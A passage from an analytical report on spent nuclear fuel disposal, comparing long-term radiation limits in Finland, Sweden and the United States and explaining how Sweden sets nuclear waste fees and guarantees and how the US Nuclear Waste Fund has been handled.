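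A risk limit measures harm more completely than a dose limit, because an unlikely danger is less bad than a certain one. But an operator can meet a risk limit by arguing that a failure is improbable, and probabilities for events in the year 60,000 are hard to check. Under the dose limit, the dispute is instead over which events count as expected. For other events, such as rock movements that break canisters, STUK also has to rely on probability. It requires that events causing significant exposure be very unlikely, without giving a number.

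These national limits can be compared with the IAEA's general criteria for waste disposal, which its guide *SSG-29 Near Surface Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* repeats. Members of the public should receive no more than 1 mSv a year from all planned sources of radiation. Because a repository is only one source, designers should keep its share to 0.3 mSv a year, or a risk of around one in 100,000. The Finnish and Swedish limits are well below this, as is the American limit for the first 10,000 years. The later American limit is more than three times the IAEA figure for a single facility, and would let one repository expose a person to the full 1 mSv a year.

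### How long each limit lasts

Finland's dose limit applies for as long as an operator can assess people's exposure "with sufficient reliability", and for at least several thousand years. After that, the operator must meet limits on how much of each radioactive substance escapes into the surroundings each year.

STUK sets these release limits in becquerels, a unit of radioactivity equal to one atomic decay per second. The strictest is 0.03 billion becquerels a year, for plutonium, radium and several similar elements that emit alpha particles, which are most harmful inside the body. Iodine-129 has a limit of 0.1 billion, carbon-14 has 0.3 billion, and palladium-107, the least restricted, has 100 billion. The limits apply jointly. The operator divides each release by its limit, and the results must add up to less than one.

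Suppose that in some distant year a repository releases 0.012 billion becquerels of plutonium, 0.04 billion of iodine-129 and 0.03 billion of carbon-14. The total is

0.012/0.03 + 0.04/0.1 + 0.03/0.3 = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9,

so the repository passes. If the iodine doubled, the total would be 1.3 and the repository would fail, even though each substance would still be within its own limit.

The change from dose limits to release limits makes sense because doses depend on where people dig wells, what they eat and whether the lake still exists, all of which could change within a few centuries. Releases depend on copper, clay and rock, which change far more slowly and which engineers can study now. The decree requires STUK to set the release limits so that the effects are at most comparable to those of natural radioactive materials in the earth's crust, and insignificant on a large scale. Operators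 must still estimate doses for this later period with simplified models of the landscape. Beyond a million years, STUK accepts mainly supporting arguments, such as comparisons with natural deposits that have stayed in place for a very long time.

Sweden keeps the same risk limit throughout but changes what the operator has to show. For the first thousand years after closure, the authority expects detailed calculations of the effects on people and the environment. For spent fuel, the risk analysis then has to cover at least about 100,000 years, or one full ice age cycle, because the weight of an ice sheet and the water beneath it are likely to put the greatest strain on the rock. After that, the analysis continues for as long as it helps show how to improve the repository, up to a million years. According to the authority's guidance, comparing a calculated risk strictly with the limit makes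 little sense in this last period.

The American rule also runs to a million years, but only because a court threw out an earlier version.

### Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write a safety standard specifically for Yucca Mountain. It also asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on scientific questions, to study what the standard should contain. By law, the EPA's rule had to be "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings.

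*Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, the academy's 1995 report, found no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years, as the American rules for other nuclear waste repositories did. The geology at Yucca Mountain was stable enough to assess over about a million years. The greatest risk to people might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after closure, so the academy recommended that the standard apply at the time of greatest risk.

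In 2001 the EPA issued a rule limiting the radiation dose to 0.15 mSv a year for 10,000 years. The Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the peak dose after 10,000 years, but no limit applied to it. The EPA argued that predictions over longer periods were too uncertain to use in licensing decisions, and that 10,000 years was consistent with its other waste rules.

The length of the test mattered a great deal at this site. The department planned to put the fuel in containers made of a very corrosion-resistant metal and expected most of them to last well beyond 10,000 years. A test that ended at 10,000 years would have mostly measured the containers and shown very little about the mountain, which was the reason for choosing Nevada.

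Nevada and several environmental groups sued because they thought the rule too weak. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sued over separate limits that the EPA had placed on groundwater. A federal appeals court in Washington decided the challenges together in July 2004, in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*. Nevada won its challenge to the 10,000-year period, and the institute lost its challenge to the groundwater limits.

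The judges objected that Congress had required the EPA to follow the academy's findings and the agency had not done so. They did not hold that 10,000 years was an unreasonable period. The EPA pointed to a passage in which the academy accepted that choosing a time period also involves policy questions. The court replied that the agency might have taken the academy's advice and adjusted it for policy reasons, but that it had "unabashedly rejected" the advice and adopted a period the academy had specifically argued against. The court struck down the cut-off and the matching part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rule, and told the EPA either to write a standard consistent with the academy's report or to ask Congress for permission to depart from it.

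The judgment protected people in the year 300,000 without giving them any rights. They gained this protection because Congress had required the EPA to follow the findings of outside scientists, and because a state that didn't want the waste had a reason to enforce this. If the 1992 law had left out that requirement, the EPA would probably have kept its cut-off.

The EPA's first proposed replacement, in 2005, kept the limit of 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 3.5 mSv a year from then to a million years. The agency justified the higher limit as roughly the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado, where levels are much higher and residents don't seem concerned. After heavy criticism, it lowered that limit to 1 mSv a year in the final rule of 2008.

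### Whether later people get less protection

The American rule appears to treat people unequally according to when they are born. It allows someone living near Yucca Mountain 9,999 years after closure to receive up to 0.15 mSv a year. A few years later, it allows her daughter to receive up to 1 mSv a year, which carries nearly seven times the cancer risk, though the mountain has not changed.

The usual defence is that the later limit is looser because knowledge about that period is poorer, and not because the people matter less. There is something to this, and a calculation shows how it works. The 2008 rule compares the limit with the mean of many simulated doses. When an estimate may be wrong by some factor in either direction, statisticians often describe it with a lognormal distribution, in which

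mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ measures the spread. Suppose the middle estimate of the dose is 0.05 mSv. If the true figure could plausibly be seven times higher or lower, σ is about 1 and the mean is 0.08 mSv. If it could be fifty times higher or lower, σ is about 2 and the mean rises to 0.37 mSv. The middle estimate hasn't changed, but the first repository would meet a limit of 0.15 mSv and the second would not. As predictions reach further ahead the spread grows, so a site could fail the stricter limit in the distant future simply because nobody can predict that far with any precision.

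This defence is weak because the mean is the right number to care about. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, the expected number of cancers depends on the mean dose, so someone with a mean dose of 0.37 mSv faces a higher expected risk than someone with a mean dose of 0.08 mSv. The possibility of a very bad outcome is part of that risk. A looser limit therefore allows more expected harm, whatever the reason for loosening it. The 2005 proposal would have allowed even more, because it compared the later limit with the median dose, which leaves out most of the effect of the worst possible outcomes.

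A second defence is that 1 mSv is the limit for members of the public today, so nobody in the distant future would be exposed to more than is legal now. This satisfies the IAEA's principle, quoted earlier, that effects on future generations must not exceed levels acceptable today, but only if the principle is read generously. Today's limit of 1 mSv covers all planned sources combined, and nobody now living near Yucca Mountain would have to accept that much from the repository alone.

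The better argument for the American limit is that if a site is rejected, the fuel stays in storage that is safe only while someone guards it. A limit so strict that no site could ever prove compliance over a million years would keep it there. It might be fair to accept a somewhat higher risk to people in the year 300,000 to remove a larger one from everybody who lives before then. This is a reason to compare the repository with the alternatives, but it would justify 1 mSv only if the stricter limit had been too strict for the repository to meet, which seems not to have been the case. In its 2008 licence application, the Department of Energy calculated a mean dose that peaked at about 0.02 mSv a year over the million years, far below even the limit for the early period.

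The step in the American limit is small when measured as a discount on future health. A fall in protection by a factor of 6.7 over 10,000 years is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.02 percent a year. At the 2 or 3 percent that financial planners use, an injury 10,000 years away would count for almost nothing. Critics of the step mostly object that it is unnecessary.

Sweden's approach is probably the fairest of the three. By keeping the limit constant and relaxing the standard of proof, the authority admits that it knows less about the distant future without promising less to the people who will live there. Its weakness is that nobody strictly enforces the limit after 100,000 years, whereas the American limit at least gives a regulator a number on which to refuse a licence. This could be fixed by keeping one limit for the whole period and requiring a comparison with it throughout,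 a test that the department's own figures suggest Yucca Mountain would have passed.

Finland is harder to judge because its later limits use a different unit. Natural doses are many times higher than 0.1 mSv, so releases comparable to natural radioactivity could in principle expose a few people to more than that. The other condition, that effects must be insignificant on a large scale, protects everyone else. Finland changes its limits once doses can no longer be assessed reliably, which is more principled than changing them after a round number of years, but it leaves STUK to decide when that is.

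### Changes since 2025

Finland's parliament has adopted a new Nuclear Energy Act just as the first repository is about to open (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). The Act's general principles require a nuclear facility to be as safe as reasonably practical measures can make it, and safety measures to be in proportion to the risks.

The limits for people living near a closed repository are in the old decree, which the government will repeal. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government Decree on Nuclear Facilities* (2026), a plan for the replacement, lists dose limits for normal operation and accidents among the new decree's aims, but has no separate item for doses after closure. The ministry planned to consult on a draft later in 2026. STUK, which is also revising its own regulations, aims to keep the current level of safety, so a much weaker limit seems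 unlikely.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the straight-line model of radiation risk. The order does not change the Yucca Mountain limits, which the EPA sets. But if regulators abandoned the model, the calculation in the table above would no longer support those limits, and the case for loosening limits on small doses would apply to people alive now as well as to later generations.

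Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK found in August 2026 that Onkalo met the safety requirements, but new limits could still affect the fuel there. Under the current regulation, Posiva has to update its safety case at periodic reviews and once more before it closes the tunnels. Finns can therefore keep revising what they consider acceptable until the 2120s. After that the fuel will be sealed in, and a stricter limit would help people near the site only if someone dug it up.

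## Estimating the cost and setting the fee in Sweden

A safety limit determines how much copper, clay and tunnelling a repository needs, and therefore affects what it costs. The owners of Sweden's six working reactors plan to shut them down by 2045, but SKB and the plant owners will be spending money on the waste into the 2090s, almost half a century after the reactors stop selling electricity. Sweden therefore re-estimates the remaining cost every three years and adjusts the fee on the reactors' electricity while they are still running.

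### The three-year cycle

The reactor owners must give Riksgälden, the debt office, an estimate of all remaining costs by the end of September every third year. SKB prepares it for them, and its *Plan 2025* (2025) is the thirty-third since 1982. Riksgälden then has a year to review the estimate, ask operators, municipalities and other authorities for comments, and propose fees and guarantees for the next three years. The government decides the fees and guarantees.

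SKB starts from engineering calculations for each part of the programme, such as making the canisters or dismantling a plant. It then adjusts for wages and material prices that don't follow consumer prices. Finally, it simulates many possible outcomes and takes the average, because the rules require the probability-weighted mean of the costs. The mean can be well above the most likely cost. If a tunnel has an 80 percent chance of costing SEK 10 billion and a 20 percent chance of costing SEK 20 billion, the most likely cost is SEK 10 billion but the mean is SEK 12 billion. In the latest estimate, the simulation step added 21.1 percent.

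The fee also covers research, but owners pay directly for the waste from day-to-day running. About 3.5 percent of the costs charged to the fund are the authorities' costs for supervision, managing the money and informing the public.

The cycle has been less regular in practice. In September 2023 Riksgälden proposed fees for 2024 to 2026, but the government adopted them for 2024 only and asked Riksgälden to calculate the effect of assuming that reactors run for 60 years instead of 50. The government then based the 2025 fees on 50 years and the 2026 fees on 60, so the operators had a different fee in each of the three years.

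### The balance rule

By law, each operator's account has to balance at the start of a fee period:

share of the fund + present value of future fees = present value of future costs.

For an operator with running reactors, future fees depend on how much electricity it sells. If C is the present value of its costs, A its share of the fund and E its discounted output, the fee per kilowatt-hour is

F = (C − A) / E.

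Discounted output is the sum of future kilowatt-hours, with each year's output discounted as money would be. The discounting is needed because a fee paid in 2040 has less time to earn a return than one paid next year, and so is worth less to the fund today.

Suppose an operator has costs with a present value of SEK 40 billion, a fund share of SEK 32 billion and a discounted output of 200 billion kilowatt-hours. The fee has to raise the remaining SEK 8 billion, which takes SEK 0.04, or 4 öre, per kilowatt-hour. If the cost estimate rises by 10 percent to SEK 44 billion, the shortfall grows to SEK 12 billion and the fee rises to 6 öre. The fee rises by half because the fund share stays the same, so fees that had to cover only a fifth of the original estimate must also cover the whole increase.

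The four Swedish reactor companies together are in a similar position. Riksgälden put the present value of their costs at SEK 109.1 billion at the end of March 2026. The fund held 82.0 billion, and fees must raise the remaining 27.2 billion. A 10 percent rise in costs would therefore increase the fees by about 40 percent.

A shortfall found later also requires a larger fee increase, because the operators have less electricity left to sell. Riksgälden expects the six reactors to produce about 850 terawatt-hours from 2026 until they close. Ignoring discounting, a shortfall of SEK 10 billion would add 1.2 öre per kilowatt-hour if spread over all of that output. With only 100 terawatt-hours left to sell, it would add 10 öre.

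Another weakness of a fee per kilowatt-hour is that it brings in nothing while a reactor is shut down. Oskarshamn's only working reactor was out of operation for most of 2025, which is why Riksgälden has proposed raising the plant's fee from 5.3 to 6.3 öre. Barsebäck pays a fixed sum each year because its two reactors closed in 1999 and 2005 and no longer produce electricity.

In Sweden each operator has its own fee and its own account, whereas every American utility paid the same flat fee. According to the Nuclear Waste Fund's *History*, one operator's money can't cover another's shortfall, and an operator gets back anything left over once all its waste is dealt with. This gives operators a reason to keep costs down, but it also means that Ringhals' money would not help if Oskarshamn's owner failed.

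### The discount curve

Riksgälden uses a discount rate curve, with a different rate for each number of years ahead, to match the fund's expected return. The rates differ because investors demand different returns for lending over different periods.

For payments up to ten years away, Riksgälden takes market interest rates on swaps, contracts in which banks and investors exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, and subtracts 0.15 percentage points. No reliable market exists for very distant payments, so beyond twenty years the curve uses a long-run rate from the European insurance regulator. This rate is expected inflation plus the average inflation-adjusted short-term interest rate since 1961, and is 3.30 percent for 2027. Between ten and twenty years, it blends the two rates.

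It then adds 1.3 percentage points to the rate for every time horizon, because the fund may invest in shares and other assets that should earn more than a risk-free loan. For the distant future, the rate settles near 4.6 percent, or roughly 2.5 percent after 2 percent inflation.

The calculation needs an inflation forecast because SKB estimates costs in constant prices, while the discount curve includes inflation. Riksgälden used to derive this forecast from the gap between the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. Its forecast now starts from a survey of money market traders and moves gradually to the central bank's 2 percent target. The new method is easier for outsiders to check, and it raised the proposed fees by 0.5 to 0.8 öre.

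### Forty years of low estimates

SKB's current estimates put the total cost of the Swedish programme at SEK 257 billion, including money already spent. Since 2001 the estimated total has grown by an average of 4.2 percent a year after inflation, a rate that doubles it in about 17 years. Calculated from that rate, the 2001 estimate was roughly SEK 96 billion in today's prices.

Some of the growth came from assuming longer reactor lifetimes, since a reactor that runs longer produces more spent fuel. The rules set the assumed operating life at 25 years per reactor before 2007, then 40, then 50 and now 60. But the estimate also grew while that assumption stayed the same, by 5.0 percent a year between 2007 and 2013 and by 2.8 percent a year between 2016 and 2022.

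Today's estimate is above the 90th percentile of every uncertainty analysis SKB made from 2007 to 2019, so each analysis gave a total this high less than a one in ten chance. It is also above the maximum in the 2008 analysis. The comparison is a little unfair because those analyses covered fewer years of operation. But SKB's latest figure for the remaining cost was SEK 151.0 billion with 50 years of operation, and Riksgälden reports 166.7 billion with 60 years. The two figures may differ in other ways too, but the gap of about 16 billion suggests that longer operation can't explain most of the growth.

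The total is now 9.1 percent, or about SEK 21 billion, higher than the 2022 estimate on the same 60-year assumption, which is the largest increase for some time. Engineering costs account for about SEK 10 billion of this, including 4.6 billion for dismantling the plants. The cost of making the canisters rose from SEK 12.9 billion to 15.1 billion because SKB still has to develop ways to control the quality of their parts. The rest of the increase comes mostly from the additions for prices and uncertainty.

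The larger addition for uncertainty is probably an improvement. SKB brought in an outside moderator who ran calibration exercises, in which analysts practise giving ranges that contain the right answer as often as they claim. Their ranges widened, and the standard deviation of the possible costs rose from 14.1 percent of the mean to 21.9 percent. Riksgälden thinks the true uncertainty is higher still, and uses 25 percent when it calculates guarantees. It has asked SKB to check its ranges against the actual overruns on similar large projects, which SKB has promised to consider for 2028.

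The two also disagree about how to forecast prices. SKB stopped following some of the official guidelines for forecasting wages and the price of materials. Riksgälden and the National Institute of Economic Research, a government forecasting agency, both judged SKB's reasons very weak, and Riksgälden made SKB revise the figures.

Riksgälden calls the record of underestimates worrying, but it decided not to look for further causes this time, to give SKB room to finish changing its methods. It will resume the deeper review in 2028. That is understandable, but it means that the fees for 2027 to 2029 rest on a lighter review than earlier fees did, just after SKB made its biggest revision.

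Low estimates shift costs from earlier customers to later ones. People who bought nuclear electricity in the 1990s paid a fee based on a much lower estimate of the repository's cost, and people who buy it in the 2030s will pay the difference. If the estimate keeps growing even at the slower pace of 2016 to 2022, it will rise 8.6 percent between one three-year review and the next. One such increase in the remaining costs alone would be SEK 9.4 billion, about a third of what the fees still have to raise.

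### Two changes that held the fees down

Despite the higher estimate, the proposed fees for 2027 to 2029 are close to those for 2026. The table's 2024 fees are those proposed in the Swedish National Debt Office's *Debt Office's proposed nuclear waste fees for 2024–2026* (2023), which the government adopted for that year.

| Operator | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Proposed for 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
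| Forsmark, öre per kWh | 4.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Oskarshamn, öre per kWh | 7.5 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Ringhals, öre per kWh | 8.6 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Barsebäck, SEK million a year | 264 | 370 | 349 | 296 |

The drop between 2025 and 2026 came from a change in the assumed operating life of reactors. Riksgälden's *Konsekvensanalys av ändrat drifttidsantagande*, the impact analysis the government had asked for, calculated that Ringhals would pay 10.0 öre with 50 years of operation and 5.3 öre with 60. Ten more years of operation produces more spent fuel, but the repository, the canister factory and the dismantling are needed anyway, so their costs are spread over many more kilowatt-hours.

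Sixty years of operation is a reasonable forecast, since the owners have invested to make it possible. But none of the six reactors that have closed at the four plants reached 50 years. Oskarshamn closed two between 2015 and 2017, and Ringhals closed one around the end of 2019 and another around the end of 2020. If another reactor closes early, its owner will have paid a lower fee for years because the forecast counted electricity that was never produced, and will owe the balance without that reactor's sales to pay it from.

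The second change was to the discount rate. From 1 July 2026 the government raised the add-on for risky investments from 0.75 to 1.3 percentage points. Take a bill of SEK 1 billion due in 40 years and a risk-free rate of 3 percent:

- with the old add-on, 1,000 / 1.0375^40 = SEK 229 million
- with the new one, 1,000 / 1.043^40 = SEK 186 million

The operator now needs almost a fifth less in the fund today for the same bill.

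Riksgälden's step-by-step account of the fee for Ringhals separates the effects:

1. The fee for 2026 is 5.3 öre.
2. Changes in the markets since then, together with the higher fees paid in 2025, would lower it to 3.2 öre.
3. SKB's new cost estimate raises it to 6.5 öre.
4. The new inflation forecast raises it to 7.3 öre.
5. The higher add-on lowers it to 5.4 öre.

The order of the steps affects the size of each. In the third step, a 9.1 percent rise in the programme's total cost roughly doubled the Ringhals fee because of the balance rule described above. The higher add-on then cancelled more than half of that increase, and it cut Barsebäck's yearly payment from SEK 602 million to SEK 296 million.

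Lowering the fee this way doesn't reduce the cost of the repository. If the fund earns the extra return, the lower fee for today's customers was justified. If it doesn't, the fee on electricity not yet sold will rise after a later review shows the gap.

Riksgälden's proposal is not final. In its covering letter, Riksgälden (2026) asked for comments by 31 August. It was due to send the government a final version in September 2026, with market data updated to the end of June. The current fees apply only to 2026, so the operators need a government decision before January.

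### What the fund has earned

For its first fourteen years the fund kept its money in an account at the central bank. In 1996 it became responsible for managing its own assets, which it at first deposited at the debt office. It bought government bonds from 2002 and covered mortgage bonds, which are secured by home loans, from 2009. Since 2018 it has also been able to buy shares and corporate bonds.

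This cautious approach has done well over its whole life. According to Kärnavfallsfonden's *Hemställan om förordningsändring* (2025), a petition from the agency that manages the fund, operators have paid in SEK 62 billion since 1982, the investments have earned 66 billion, and the programme has spent 47 billion. More than half the money came from returns, which is why the assumed rate has so much influence on the fee.

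Returns were worse in recent years, averaging −1.93 percent a year after inflation over the five years to 2024, according to the Nuclear Waste Fund. At that rate, SEK 100 shrinks to about SEK 91 in purchasing power over five years. If the fund had earned 2 percent a year after inflation, the SEK 100 would have grown to about SEK 110. The worst year was 2022, when interest rates rose sharply. The fund's safer portfolio of bonds lost 8.9 percent and its riskier portfolio lost 14.2 percent, while consumer prices rose.

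The loss hurt the operators less than these figures suggest, because higher interest rates also reduced the present value of future bills. Inflation partly offset this by raising wages and the price of canisters. The recovery since then has been decent, with a return of 5.49 percent in 2024, or 4.69 percent after inflation, according to the Nuclear Waste Fund's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Shares accounted for most of the difference. Between 2019 and 2024, the riskier portfolio returned an average of 10.3 percent a year and the safer one 0.32 percent, both before inflation. The rules allowed at most 40 percent of each operator's money in the riskier portfolio, and the agency's own policy lowered the limit to 38 percent.

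In its petition of December 2025, Kärnavfallsfonden argued that these rules were too strict. The Swedish state pension funds need to keep only 20 percent in low-risk assets. Kärnavfallsfonden also looked at seven foreign counterparts, and all but those in Britain and Spain held far more in shares and alternative investments than it did. It found that a portfolio of 60 percent corporate bonds, 30 percent low-volatility American shares and 10 percent Swedish shares would earn 0.5 percentage points more a year with no more risk. If the fund kept 15 percent in government and mortgage bonds so that it could always pay its bills, the gain would be 0.35 percentage points.

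The petition also proposed shortening the period for which each operator must hold enough safe assets to cover its expected net withdrawals, from 20 years to 10. Under the 20-year rule, Forsmark would have had to start selling shares in the mid-2030s and would have had none left by 2064, about 20 years before its last expenses. Under the 10-year rule, it can keep its full holding until about 20 years before its last expenses, then sell gradually and hold only safer assets for the last 10 years. The agency estimated that the two changes together would increase the present value of future returns by about SEK 15 billion. The government made both changes, which took effect on the same day as the higher add-on.

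The add-on went up by more than the agency's estimate of the gain. It rose by 0.55 percentage points, whereas the new rules should add 0.35 to the return, so the rest has to come from the old add-on having been too low. It may well have been. If shares earn 3 points more than a risk-free loan and corporate bonds 0.5 points more, a fund with 40 percent in shares and 45 percent in corporate bonds would earn

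0.40 × 3 + 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 points

above the risk-free rate, slightly more than the new add-on. A premium of 3 points for shares is an assumption, though, and at 2 points the total falls to about 1.0. Riksgälden also has to apply the add-on to every year, including the final decade, when the ten-year rule will leave the fund with no shares at all. The curve is a little too optimistic about those last years.

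The agency's claim that risk stays the same also depends on how one measures it. The agency used the year-to-year variation of the whole portfolio, which holding both shares and bonds can partly reduce. But shares and corporate bonds often fall together in a deep recession, when a power company is also most likely to be in financial trouble.

The companies that pay the fees proposed two members of the agency's board, and the petition lists lower operating costs for reactors among the benefits. Those companies have a reason to prefer somewhat more investment risk than taxpayers would. If investments do well, the fee falls and any surplus goes back to the operator, but the state pays for losses that the operator and its guarantees can't cover.

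### Guarantees in case the fees stop

The balance rule depends on operators continuing to pay, so the law also requires two kinds of collateral. The first, the financing amount, is the difference between the cost of dealing with waste that already exists and the operator's share of the fund. It roughly covers the fees the operator has yet to pay. The second, the supplementary amount, covers the risk that costs are higher or returns lower than expected.

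To set the supplementary amount, Riksgälden uses a model from Ortec Finance, a consultancy whose system is also used by insurers and pension funds. The model simulates many possible futures for interest rates, share prices, inflation, wages and the scale of the work, up to the last year of the programme. It assumes that the operator pays no more fees and provides no new guarantees. The operator's share of the fund and both kinds of collateral must together be large enough that money is left at the end in 90 percent of these futures.

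The operator in the earlier example shows roughly how this works. It has a fund share of SEK 32 billion and expected costs of SEK 40 billion, so its financing amount is SEK 8 billion if all the waste already exists. Suppose the costs follow a bell curve with Riksgälden's standard deviation of 25 percent. In 90 percent of cases they will then be below

40 × (1 + 1.28 × 0.25) = SEK 52.8 billion.

Covering that takes SEK 20.8 billion on top of the fund share, so the supplementary amount is SEK 12.8 billion. The real supplementary amounts are proportionally larger, partly because returns and prices can also turn out worse than expected.

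| Proposed collateral for 2027–2029, SEK billion | Financing amount | Supplementary amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forsmark | 6.5 | 25.3 | 31.8 |
| Oskarshamn | 6.9 | 13.4 | 20.2 |
| Ringhals | 8.1 | 21.8 | 29.9 |
| Barsebäck | 0.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| All four | 22.3 | 65.4 | 87.7 |

The guarantees total more than the SEK 82 billion already invested in the fund. Together, the guarantees and the fund come to about SEK 170 billion on paper, some 55 percent above the expected present value of the costs. The 90 percent test still leaves a one-in-ten chance that the money runs out, but only if an operator stops paying altogether. The risk to taxpayers is a good deal smaller if operators keep paying and the government adjusts the fees every three years.

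The risk of a shortfall is larger than the model suggests if the model assumes too narrow a spread of costs, as it has for most of the programme's history. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 percent should help. The quality of the guarantees is a separate problem, because a parent company can fail along with its subsidiary. Vattenfall, the main owner of Forsmark and Ringhals, belongs to the Swedish state. If the fund ever calls on Vattenfall's guarantee, part of the cost will fall on the public that the guarantee is supposed to protect.

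The test is also expensive for the owner of a new reactor, who starts with nothing in the fund and has to provide collateral for almost the whole cost. Existing operators have had forty years to build up their shares. For a single new reactor of 1,259 megawatts, Riksgälden calculated a supplementary amount of SEK 39 billion, even with the proposed state support for fixed costs. That support would be a fixed lump sum, so the owner would carry the entire risk of cost overruns.

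The government has asked Riksgälden how the state could reduce this burden by taking on some of the risk. Riksgälden's *Delredovisning 2 av uppdrag att utreda finansiering av kärnavfall från nya reaktorer* proposes ways to do so while keeping the existing system of fees and guarantees. This would shift that risk from the company that sells the electricity to future taxpayers, and SKB's record suggests the cost overruns could be large.

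## Keeping the money for its purpose in the United States and Finland

The main financial risk in Sweden is that the waste fund will be too small. The American fund holds roughly six times as much as Sweden's, earns more than twice as much in interest each year as customers used to pay in, and spends almost nothing. Finland's fund is far smaller and for decades lent most of its money back to the companies that had paid into it, yet Finland is the only one of the three countries with a finished repository. The reason is less the size of the funds than who has to dispose of the waste and what happens to the money if they don't.

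### The 1982 bargain

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, each utility signed a standard contract with the Department of Energy. The utility agreed to pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity sold from 7 April 1983, and the department promised to start taking the utility's spent fuel by January 1998. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year contributed $10 a year.

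Utilities also owed a one-time fee for fuel they had used before that date. Some chose to pay it only when the government collected the fuel, and they still owe it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists unpaid one-time fees in eight states, which add up to about $2.8 billion with interest, including $1.27 billion in Illinois.

The Act required the Secretary of Energy to review every year whether the fee would cover the cost, and to propose a change if it would not. No Secretary proposed one before a court intervened in 2013. By then, inflation had cut the fee's value by more than half.

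The bargain had a weakness that was easy to overlook in 1982. The government did not have to meet its obligation for fifteen years, and its ability to do so depended on future Congresses, whereas the utilities had to pay every quarter and the Department could see at once if a payment was missing.

### How the government missed the deadline

The executive branch was originally supposed to compare sites for two repositories and submit its choices to Congress. By 1986 the Department had narrowed the search for the first site to Nevada, Texas and Washington State. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison and told the Department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department had already spent $109 million from the fund on the second repository, for which no site was ever chosen.

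When the 1998 deadline passed, the Department was still studying the mountain. It recommended the site in 2002, Nevada's governor objected, and Congress overrode him. In 2010 the Obama administration dropped the project, tried to withdraw the licence application permanently, and closed the office that ran the programme. Harry Reid, Nevada's senior senator and the Senate majority leader at the time, had opposed the project for most of his career.

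Washington and South Carolina, which hold waste from nuclear weapons production, sued to revive the licensing. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to continue its review, for which it had only about $11 million left. The review found in 2015 that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect public health for a million years, according to the committee memo in Hill Heat. About 300 objections from other parties still await a hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, the first Trump administration asked in three successive budgets for money to restart the programme, and Congress refused each time. No administration has asked since. Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows.

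The project failed because one state objected strongly, the other states cared only moderately, and the work needed a new vote every year. Lack of money was not the cause, and the regulator's review did not find the mountain unsafe.

### The ruling that ended the fee

After 2010, customers were still paying about $750 million a year towards a programme that had no office and no site. The national association of state utility regulators sued together with the industry in *NARUC v. DOE*. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington found that the Secretary had not properly reviewed whether the fee was still needed, and gave the Department six months to redo the review.

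The second review forecast the fund's balance at the end of the programme, more than a century away. The answer lay somewhere between a deficit of $2 trillion and a surplus of $4.9 trillion. Such a range sounds absurd, but compound interest produces it easily. A fund of $30 billion that earns 2 percent a year above inflation grows to about $217 billion in a century:

30 × 1.02^100 ≈ 217.

At 4 percent it grows to about $1,515 billion. Sweden faces the same uncertainty and corrects its fee every three years, so nobody has to rely on a forecast for 2120.

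The judges thought a range that wide was useless for deciding whether the fee was too high or too low. They also objected that the Department had used the cost of Yucca Mountain to estimate the cost of an unknown repository, while insisting that Yucca Mountain was no longer an option. In November 2013 they ordered the Secretary to propose a fee of zero, to last until the Department followed the Act again or Congress passed a different plan. The fee ended in May 2014.

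This reading of the statute seems right, since nobody can check a price for an unspecified service. But it fits poorly with the principle that the people who use the electricity should pay for the waste. American reactors produce about 2,000 tons of spent fuel a year, or about 25,000 tons since the fee stopped, and the customers who used that electricity have paid nothing to dispose of the fuel. At the old rate they would have paid about $9 billion. If the fund turns out to be too small, other people will have to make up the difference.

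### What the accounts show

The US government's financial year ends on 30 September. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*.

| $ million | 1983 to September 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from utilities | 21,790 | 8 |
| Received from the government for weapons waste | 3,768 | 0 |
| Interest, gains and other revenue | 37,349 | 1,947 |
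| Other appropriations | 36 | 8 |
| Spending | 11,513 | 22 |
| Balance at the end (change over the year in the last column) | 51,435 | +1,932 |

Interest and investment gains make up almost 60 percent of the money the fund has received. Since 1983 the programme has spent less than half of what utilities and the government paid in, so it has never needed to use the interest. In fiscal 2025 the fund earned as much in about four days as the programme spent all year.

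The balance often given for September 2024, $52.2 billion, appears to include about $2.7 billion that utilities still owed. Counted the same way, the total for September 2025 is $54.2 billion. The fund looks as if it shrank over that year only when the 2024 figure is compared with a 2025 balance that leaves out the money owed.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) reports that the audit firm KPMG found the fund's financial statements fair in all material respects. KPMG's one significant criticism was that the Department was lax about who could get into the financial systems and what they could do there. This kind of audit tests whether the money is where the accounts place it, but not whether anyone is using it for what the customers paid for.

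The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists $54.2 billion in assets for the Nuclear Waste Fund. Nearly all of that has a matching liability under advances and deferred revenue, which is how a business records money that customers have paid for something it hasn't delivered.

### Why the balance stays where it is

The fund lends its money to the government by buying US Treasury securities, and the government spends it on whatever Congress has approved that year. The securities are a very safe claim on the Treasury. When the Department wants to redeem $1 billion of them to dig tunnels, the Treasury has to tax, borrow from the public or cut other spending to provide the money.

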